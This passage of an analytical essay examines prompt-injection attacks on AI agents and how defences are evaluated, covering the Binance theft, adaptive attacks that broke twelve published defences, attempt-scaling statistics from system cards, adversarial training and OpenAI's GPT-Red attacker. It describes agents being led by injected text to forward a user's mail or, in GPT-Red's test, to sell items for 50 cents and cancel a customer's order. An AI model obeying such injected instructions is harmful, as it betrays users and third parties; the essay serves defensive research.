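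The largest theft of 2026 to involve an AI tool also consisted mostly of familiar steps. Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), it went roughly as follows:

- In June an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced the device, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
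- In September the attackers posed as recruiters and got another employee to download a malicious "assignment".
- On 20 October they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices.
- Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal considers the AI tool the new element and says the other steps did not require language models. It is unclear whether the attackers fooled the tool's model or used the tool with stolen access. If they only had stolen access, research on prompt injection would not have helped. Tighter permissions might have helped in either case.

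The defences recommended against two waves of malware in May and June 2026 were not new either. The malware spread through software packages and abused the configuration files of AI coding assistants, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, which summarises an OWASP report. OWASP's advice for these and other incidents was to isolate networks, narrow the scope of credentials, control who can publish software, and monitor agents.

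Premise 3 therefore holds, but it supports a narrower research programme than people sometimes claim, because companies could prevent many losses now with methods they already know.

### Premise 4: defences are slow and designs are sticky

The history of adversarial examples supports the first half of this premise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and reported getting around seven of them. A published defence may be only the start of a long process. Writing for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem that one solves and then leaves behind.

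This history could support or weaken the case for urgency. An early start is valuable if defences take years to develop. But if they usually fail, more funding may produce more failed defences, and the argument then depends on an unstated assumption that earlier or larger research efforts would bring a working defence sooner.

There is less direct evidence that AI designs are hard to change. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect models to tools, and hundreds of thousands of developers used core software for it that had a severe flaw. A patch could fix that flaw, but changing how the protocol handles trust would be harder, because the makers of many separate tools and agents would have to adopt the change. On the other hand, a project that releases a new version every eight hours can change its own code quickly. The premise is probably right about shared standards and habits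 that users rely on, but weaker for the internals of a single product.

### What a delay costs

An example with invented numbers shows why growth makes delay more harmful. Suppose a flaw affects every deployment of one kind of agent, the number of deployments doubles every six months, and a fix protects all of them as soon as it appears. Cumulative exposure is the number of unprotected deployments multiplied by the time they stay unprotected.

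Call the exposure in the first six months 1 unit. Since deployments double, the second six months add 2 units and the third add 4. A fix that takes six months leaves a total exposure of 1, while a fix that takes 18 months leaves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. In general, if deployments double every *d* months, the ratio between a fix after *s* months and a fix after *q* months is

(2^(s/d) − 1) / (2^(q/d) − 1)

which here is (2^3 − 1) / (2^1 − 1) = 7.

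The fix takes three times as long but leaves seven times the exposure. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the invented example | Exposure with the slow fix, as a multiple of the quick fix |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Deployments double every 12 months | 4.4 |
| Deployments do not grow | 3 |
| Both fixes need six more months to reach users | 5 |
| Partial protection halves exposure from month 6 | 4 |
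| Deployments stop growing at month 6 | 3.8 |

The rate of growth matters most, and nobody can know how long a doubling time will last. A delay in reaching users increases the difference between the two fixes from 6 units to 12, so the drop in their ratio from 7 to 5 is misleading.

The example also treats all deployments as equally exposed, so an agent that can only summarise web pages counts as much as one that can empty a bank account. Losses also may not rise in proportion to exposure. If attackers ignore the flaw, seven times the exposure may still cause almost no loss; if they become more active as agents become more common, losses could rise more than sevenfold. Finally, the example assumes that somebody can choose the quick fix. This is realistic for a company that has not yet installed a known protection, but researchers can only hope for a quick fix to an unsolved problem.

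### Few demonstrations have become mass attacks

Sceptics can point out that researchers have warned about attacks on learned systems for about twenty years and that most of these attacks have never become common. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version of this argument. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter the model's output, and many academic attacks use gradients to find the most effective change. The paper argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams had therefore not made defences against the academic attacks a priority.

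In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) said that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small subset of the others used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

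Their explanation was that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. Academic papers counted the queries an attack made to the model but never counted human effort. Attackers also have to beat a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers that mixed machine learning with other methods, and few events reached the deep learning at the bottom.

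*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient-based attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or freely query it. But attackers can work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

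Prompt injection changes the economics of attacks more, because it requires no gradients and hardly any expertise. Attackers write the injections in ordinary language, or occasionally in Morse code. Apruzzese and colleagues expected real attackers to use simple tactics like this. Their argument therefore casts doubt on the urgency of work on many adversarial examples, but it gives little reason to dismiss injection attacks on agents that hold money or private data. Some attackers will prefer fake job interviews as long as they work, but Google expects the balance to shift toward prompt injection as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

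The low number of recorded cases is also open to dispute. OWASP based 75% of its 2026 risk ranking on a vote among practitioners and 25% on data from 6,639 incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to block injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases.

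This may be partly true, but low numbers would look the same if few attackers were trying. The web studies help separate the two explanations because they counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. Serious attempts were rare and mostly crude, which suggests limited interest among attackers so far, at least on public web pages. This does not show that waiting is safe, because a defence that takes years to develop will arrive too late if work begins only once attackers become more interested.

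### Research on today's models may not last

A second objection is that models change so quickly that a defence built for this year's models may be useless for next year's. This is a serious problem for defences tuned to a particular model, but it matters much less for system-level defences. For example, a rule that an email assistant may write only to people in the user's address book works the same way whichever model drafts the message.

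Research can also be worth doing when the defence it produces is later broken. Carlini (2021), in a talk on attacks that matter, told researchers to care less about whether a defence is robust than about whether they learn something new. Several of the broken defences of 2018, for example, had made gradients useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool, and researchers who know about that mistake can look for it in later work. Still, the objection is a good reason to prefer research on methods, tests and system design to patches for one model.

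Better models might also learn to resist attacks without help from security researchers. The trials by Khodayari and colleagues are mildly encouraging, since the highest rate of obedience to injected instructions was among smaller models. But a company that trains a model to ignore such instructions is doing defence research, so any resistance that results is not unaided. More capable models also tend to receive more powers, and an assistant that falls for half as many injections may be no safer if it controls ten times as much money.

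### The case for limiting deployment

The most important objection is that, even if all four premises are true, perhaps companies should respond by no longer giving agents powers that nobody knows how to secure. In the invented example, freezing deployments at month 6 cuts exposure under the slow fix from 7 units to 3.8, without any progress in research. A limit can also take effect immediately, while nobody can promise when research will produce a result.

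Another argument concerns fairness. The user of an email assistant accepts a risk in return for convenience, but the people whose confidential messages are in the mailbox did not agree to it. Neither they nor the user can easily judge how secure the assistant is. Companies competing for customers have a reason to launch early, and other people bear some of the harm from their mistakes.

Limits can apply to only some uses. Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A single injected instruction can make an agent with all three leak data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", according to Help Net Security's account of OWASP's work on agents, lets an agent have two of these properties without human approval but requires a person in the loop if it has all three. The email assistant has all three, so it could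 summarise mail on its own, but a person would have to approve what it sends.

The drawbacks are considerable. Agents are useful largely because they combine these properties, and an assistant that constantly asks for permission saves less time. People may approve requests without reading them, or turn the requests off in products that allow it, such as Claude for Chrome. The forged clicks in that product also show that requiring consent protects users only if the software can tell that a person gave it. The trifecta concerns data theft, but the Grok-linked wallet lost money, so a sensible limit would also have to cover payments.

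A general halt would be hard to justify on the evidence about attacks. Most injections found on the web were harmless or ineffective, and many uses of language models involve neither secrets nor the power to act. The case for limits is much stronger for agents that read strangers' text and can move money, disclose confidential information or run commands without approval. The possible loss from these agents is large, the defence is unproven, and the limits can be narrow. For example, Binance could have given its trading service a default loss limit that users could raise.

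Research is still needed alongside such limits, because the limits themselves must withstand attack and, without research, would have to stay in place indefinitely. But they do change the purpose of the research. If the email assistant must ask before it sends anything, researchers have time to look for a reliable way to identify drafts that a stranger has influenced. Once they find one, the user can let the assistant send its other drafts without asking.

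## What it takes to show that a defence works

Suppose researchers build a detector to recognise drafts that a stranger's message has influenced. An ordinary test would run it on a few thousand past messages and count the mistakes. The result would be a poor guide to how the detector performs in use, because attackers will change their messages once they find out what it catches.

### Robustness as a worst case

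A system's robustness is its resistance to the strongest attacker that the threat model allows:

robustness = 1 − max ASR(*a*), over every attack *a* in *A*

Here *A* is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, and ASR(*a*) is the attack success rate of one of them. Each attack is a whole strategy, including what the attacker does after a failure. An attacker who may send 50 messages, revising after each failure, therefore has more strategies to choose from than an attacker who may send only one. If the best strategy works in 30% of scenarios, robustness is 70%, even if every other strategy always fails.

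Nobody can try every attack in *A*, so testers try some of them. A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that someone chose before anyone built the defence under test. Call this set *B*. If the threat model permits everything in *B*, the highest success rate in *B* cannot exceed the highest in *A*:

max ASR over *B* ≤ max ASR over *A*

The benchmark's figure for robustness is therefore either correct or too high. It rises further if testers use the average success rate over *B* instead of the highest. Adding attacks to *B* corrects the figure only if some of them work better than those already there. Measurement errors, by contrast, can make the figure too high or too low. For example, a small sample may contain unusually hard scenarios, or a model grading the results may count a refusal as a success for the attacker.

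An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defence under test. It also covers only a small part of *A*, but the attacker looks where the defence is likely to be weak. A successful attack puts an upper limit on robustness. Only a proof can give a lower limit, because a better attack may still exist when one fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the most an experiment can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

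Adaptive testing assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have made this assumption since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They do so because a design is hard to keep secret once many people use it, and much harder to replace than a key.

### What happened to defences against adversarial examples

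Researchers on image classifiers learned the value of adaptive testing slowly. Biggio and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, as did Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, and many proposed defences followed. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and in 2018 the paper on obfuscated gradients reported further breaks. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although their inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from the leading conferences.

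Two approaches held up better. The first, adversarial training, trains the model on attacked examples. In its successful form, it chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), over every permitted change δ

where *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model is. At each step of training, an inner search looks for the change that hurts the current model most, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. The formula contains a maximum for the same reason that the definition of robustness does. Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed collection of attacks, prepared in advance, quickly fails against adaptive ones. Even the better version gives protection only against the kinds of change that the inner search covers.

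The second approach is to prove a certified bound, a guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's classification of a given input. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a bound. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and picks the most common label. A slight change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so if one label wins by a large enough margin, no slight change can alter the result. This takes a lot of computation, because the system has to run the model many times for each image. The guarantee also covers only small changes, so it might not cover a large sticker on a stop sign.

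Neither approach carries over easily to the email assistant. Both depend on a limit on how much the attacker can change an input, such as a maximum change to each pixel. A stranger can write any message, so the inner search has no small, well-defined set of changes to explore, and a proof has no such set to cover.

Language models also made adaptive testing harder. An algorithm that follows the gradient can find attacks on image models better than any person could, and with little compute. Nasr and colleagues report that algorithms for finding text attacks are slow, need a lot of compute and often do worse than experts working by trial and error. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to the model (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a suffix of 20 tokens. Researchers who proposed defences for language models therefore mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose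 algorithm with little compute and did not adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how researchers tested defences against adversarial examples a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in the papers that introduced them.

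The group used four families of attack. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores how the system responds, and uses the promising inputs to produce the next batch.

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes to the text would help. They were the least reliable, because text changes in whole tokens and one different word can have unpredictable effects.
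- Reinforcement learning attacks use a second language model to write the inputs. Whenever an input scores well, training adjusts that model to produce more like it.
- Search attacks keep a population of inputs and have a language model write variations on the best ones, much as a breeder selects plants.
- Human red-teaming leaves the work to people. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

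For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the automated results, mostly as the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters tell the model which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The system repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
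| RPO | An optimised instruction tells the model to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training teaches the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training teaches the model to resist injections | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for malicious text | Above 90% for each |
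| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for malicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test task reveals whether the input has diverted a model | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | The system runs the agent twice, with different requests, and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MetaSecAlign shows how much a static benchmark can overstate a defence's robustness. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the shared set of tests for agents, succeeded against it in 2% of cases, which suggests a robustness of 98%. The search attack succeeded in 96% of cases in the same setting, so MetaSecAlign's true robustness is at most 4%.

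Part of that difference probably arises because a fixed attack typically gets one chance in each scenario, while the search attack can revise its text many times. The MELON results better isolate the effect of knowing the defence. Without information about MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time, because it found by chance inputs that caused the malicious action in one run and not in the other. With that information, its success rate rose by 19 percentage points.

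When the automated attackers targeted the separate classifiers, they also received each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider might not have, and could tell whether they were getting closer. Human competitors had only limited information but still produced 123 successful injections against the classifiers in the strictest setting, 265 against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the humans collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined efforts of many people against one algorithm, but it means that a defence that withstands a good automated attack can still fail against people.

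Many of the successful injections looked like routine business instructions. A classifier could block them only by also blocking more legitimate messages, and the classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. That has some value when most injections on public web pages are as crude as those found by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues.

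The results cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the tests used different benchmarks and the researchers attacked each defence in isolation. They also provide little evidence about system-level defences, since all twelve rely on a model to recognise or resist the attack. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have mostly tested system-level defences on static benchmarks too. One such defence withstood a small adaptive test that Narisetty's team ran, but the test used a weak model and a single handwritten attack template.

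Nasr and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence first try to break it by hand, then release it in a form that others can easily attack. They also checked every successful attack themselves. Many studies use a language model to score attacks, but an attack can fool that model as well as the system under test.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Attack success rates often look reassuringly low because they describe a single attempt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

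If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, for ten attempts and 1 − 0.953^100, or about 99%, for a hundred. The reported figures are lower, and much lower for a hundred attempts.

This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones, and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. A simple model that fits the figures well assumes that no attack works in 37% of the scenarios and that each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%.

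| Attempts | Reported | All scenarios equally hard | 37% of scenarios unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The close fit does not prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe, because other mixtures would fit about as well. In some of them, attacks on the hardest scenarios would succeed after several thousand attempts. Similarity between attempts would also flatten the curve, because an attacker who has failed with one version will probably fail with a near copy. The three figures are consistent with all of these explanations, so they are not a reliable basis for predicting the rate after a thousand attempts.

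The source of the attacks also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes the benchmark behind the figures. The security company Gray Swan built it from a public arena where thousands of expert red-teamers compete, selecting attacks that had worked on several models. The test is demanding but static, so even the 63.0% may understate what an attacker who targeted Opus 4.5 could achieve.

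Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same three figures to an adaptive test of coding agents, but the adaptive test was a separate experiment with much lower success rates. It used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Anthropic reports that when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. An adaptive attack can therefore succeed less often than the attacks in a static benchmark if the scenarios are harder or the attacker is weak, so an adaptive test is not necessarily a strong one.

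The setting also matters. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If the scenarios had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate without safeguards would have passed 99% after about 25 attempts, so here too some scenarios were much harder than others.

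These percentages also rest on few scenarios. Anthropic's 2026 computer-use test had 14, and its published rates from 2025 are consistent with the same number, so each scenario accounts for about seven percentage points. In the 2025 test, safeguards for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the success rate of single attempts from 14.2% to 9.1%. But the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, a difference of one scenario.

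### Newer models and a stronger attacker

Anthropic now reports much lower attack success rates on static benchmarks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports Gray Swan's tests of the model on a newer benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The chance of a successful attack was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The best model from another company reached 9.2% with 15 attempts. These figures can't be compared directly with the 4.7% for Opus 4.5, which came from different attacks.

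The result for a single model can change even over a short interval. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. By September, the figures for the same model were 0.4% and 4.8%. Nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added to the report in the meantime. The test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase, but the July figures clearly depended on the collection of attacks as well as the model.

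Anthropic also excludes models that contestants attacked in the competitions that supplied the benchmark. Those models usually do worse because contestants tailored the attacks to them. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining model then faces attacks developed against other models, an advantage it would lose if an attacker targeted it.

The same system card includes two adaptive tests of coding agents. Gray Swan trained a Shade attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, and then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The "probes" in the last column are safeguards that inspect what the agent's tools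 return before the model acts on it.

| Model, with thinking | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 of 40 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but was less safe against the stronger one, although the models and scenarios were the same. A company that expected determined attackers would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the first result.

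The probes appear very effective when success is measured per attempt, but almost useless when it is measured per scenario. For Fable 5.1, they blocked more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The per-attempt rate is the better guide only if each attempt requires substantial resources or is likely to alert someone.

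Fable 5.1's result also depends partly on the older Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a classifier suspects is dangerous and related to hacking. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8, and these included every successful attack. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier had sorted the requests, so the two models may not have faced equally dangerous ones. Customers still get the whole product, in which a safeguard against hacking misuse had sent attackers to a model that was easier to fool.

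A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail in use. In a test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the true success rate of attacks could still plausibly be as high as about 2.7%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes in 110 scenarios is (1 − 0.027)^110, or about 5%. This calculation allows only for chance in the choice of scenarios. It doesn't account for untried attacks, and the attacks used here came from tests against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

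### How strong an attacker to assume

One objection to these tests is that real attackers have limited time, money and knowledge. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and becomes easier to detect with every attempt.

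Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, and leave how hard it is to break to later research. They assume ample computing power, as security researchers commonly do. This assumption still allows for defences that rely on an attack needing too much computation, as much of cryptography does. But they distinguish an attack beyond any current technology from one that takes a cluster of processors a day, and do not think a defence that only forces the second is secure in the cryptographic sense.

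The objection is strongest where the defender can limit the number of attempts. If the email assistant's maker blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, a success rate after 200 attempts exaggerates the danger from that sender. But an attacker can often practise elsewhere. Anyone can subscribe to the same assistant, fill a mailbox with invented messages, and test injections there until one works. The attacker then sends the victim a single message, so the maker has no series of failures to notice. The practice mailbox will differ from the victim's, which gives the defender some protection, but probably less than the limit on attempts suggests.

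An attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the message needs no practice. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. An attack that worked 0.1% of the time would compromise one mailbox on average, while a 4.7% success rate would compromise 47. This attacker's results depend on the success rate of a single attempt, and even a low rate may be profitable.

The alternative is to measure how much a successful attack costs. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a success costs *c*/*p* on average. With invented figures of one cent per attempt and a 0.1% chance of success, that is $10. This would deter an attacker who hopes to gain $5 but not one who expects to empty a bank account. The measure suits companies because they can usually tolerate attacks that are possible but unprofitable.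 If testers also recorded the hours people spend, it would answer the complaint by Apruzzese and colleagues that academic papers count queries and ignore human effort.

Like an average success rate, an average cost can mislead. If attackers never break some scenarios, the average has no finite value, and if they break a few on the first attempt, the average hides this. A better report would give the share of scenarios that an attacker can break for $10, $100 and $1,000. It would also separate the cost of developing an attack from the cost of reusing it. An injection that costs $10,000 to develop works out at ten cents per target if the attacker sends it to 100,000 people.

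Testers still need adaptive attacks when they measure cost. They can only estimate the cost of the cheapest attack they have found, and a cheaper one may exist, so a weak test overstates the cost of an attack just as it overstates robustness. The maker of the email assistant would still have to pay skilled people to attack the detector with full knowledge of how it works, and repeat the test whenever better automated attackers made the old cost estimates out of date.

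## Prompt injection from 2022 to 2026: whether research has kept pace

Prompt injection is a good test of the claim that research produces defences. The attack was named four years ago, and researchers have since tried to stop it both inside and outside the model. The attackers in their tests have improved along with the defences.

### Two rounds of the same contest

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Defences came slowly, and two and a half years later, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) still complained of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

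AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two shared sets of tests for agents, appeared in 2024. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the benchmarks' fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because nearly every new model does so well that the scores no longer separate good defences from bad ones.

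That autumn, adaptive attacks undid much of the apparent progress. Besides the tests that broke twelve published defences, a method called RL-Hammer trained a language model by trial and error to write injections, some of which got past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Gray Swan also ran a public competition in its arena, where human contestants kept finding injections that worked on leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States, describe the competition.

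A year later, most of those human attacks had stopped working too. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks transferred from Gray Swan's arena succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The transferred attacks are a static benchmark for a model that the contestants never attacked, so the figure of under 1% resembles the near-zero scores of mid-2025. It reflects real progress against known attacks, including harder ones than before, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist someone who develops new attacks against it.

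### Training a model to resist

Much of the work behind these scores is adversarial training, the method that held up best for image classifiers. For an agent it goes roughly as follows:

1. An attacker, now usually another language model, writes injections for practice tasks in a sandbox. In one task, for instance, the user wants a summary of the day's mail, and a message in the mailbox tells the assistant to forward everything to a stranger.
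2. The developer runs the agent on each task and keeps the injections that worked.
3. The developer retrains the agent on these injections, mixed with clean tasks.
4. The attacker may then try again on the retrained agent.

The third step needs a definition of good behaviour. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a common one:

reward = *U* × (1 − *A*)

Here *U* is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task, *A* is 1 if it carries out the injected task, and each is otherwise 0. The agent gets the reward only if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. It therefore gets no reward for refusing, even though a refusal is enough to stop a jailbreak.

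In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that hardening Gemini had lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks. It also said that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks harder and costlier.

One weakness of this method is that training on a fixed collection of attacks leaves a model open to new ones. To address this, OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a form of self-play in which the attacker and defenders train at the same time. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal and one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email. It tries drafts on a defender, sees how the defender reacts, revises, and submits a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final version works, while the defender earns one for resisting it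 and finishing the original task. GPT-Red therefore has to find new attacks as the defenders learn to resist old ones.

OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

A smaller experiment gives the clearest evidence that self-play itself helped. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. This comparison separates the effect of self-play from the general improvement of models, but the experiment measured resistance to users who try to override a developer's instructions, not to text from third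 parties.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways:

- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the data from the human competition. One apparent success turned out to be a grading error.
- OpenAI had kept some material out of training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and the whole field of agentic coding. On these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
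- When GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks for the competition's scenarios, its average success rate fell with each successive OpenAI model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6.

The last figure was measured without the safeguards around the model, which would lower it. But the attacker used also helped to train GPT-5.6, and one that uses different methods might do better. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness remains far from solved, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns.

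GPT-Red can also break working systems. After letting it practise on a simulation, OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. An attacker who rehearses on a private copy of the email assistant would be using the same approach.

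### Why a bigger pile of attacks may not help

Because the second step of hardening is to keep whatever attacks work, developers may be inclined to judge an attack tool by how many it finds. To test whether that is a good guide, He et al. ran two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

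They then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested it against three kinds of attack not used in training. Zorz notes that the team chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks could already succeed on them against the unprotected model. The strongest attack hijacked the agent in 47.5% of the tasks when the model was trained on PISmith's larger collection, but in only 27.5% when it was trained on RL-Hammer's.

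The team repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, in which the agent imitates what it would have done without the injection. They also built a third attack tool, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the strongest of the three attacks hijacked, with the size of each training collection in brackets.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
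|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282) | 19 (7,132) | 8 (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (4,282) | 5 (7,132) | 1 (8,299) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671) | 11 (1,783) | 4 (2,112) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 (1,671) | 8 (1,783) | 2 (2,112) |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but only the first gap is large. The others amount to one or two tasks, and on Llama-8B the two collections were nearly the same size. The experiment shows that the size of a collection is a poor guide to its value. It does not show that more attacks make a defence worse, since PIPETTE-Red had the largest collection and produced the best defence every time.

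The likely explanation is variety. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, the easiest way to earn more reward is to use it again on the next task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both contain measures against repetition, but those measures look at wording, and a tool can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. PIPETTE-Red keeps a list of the techniques it has already used and adds a bonus to its reward:

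bonus = *S* × (1 − *E*)

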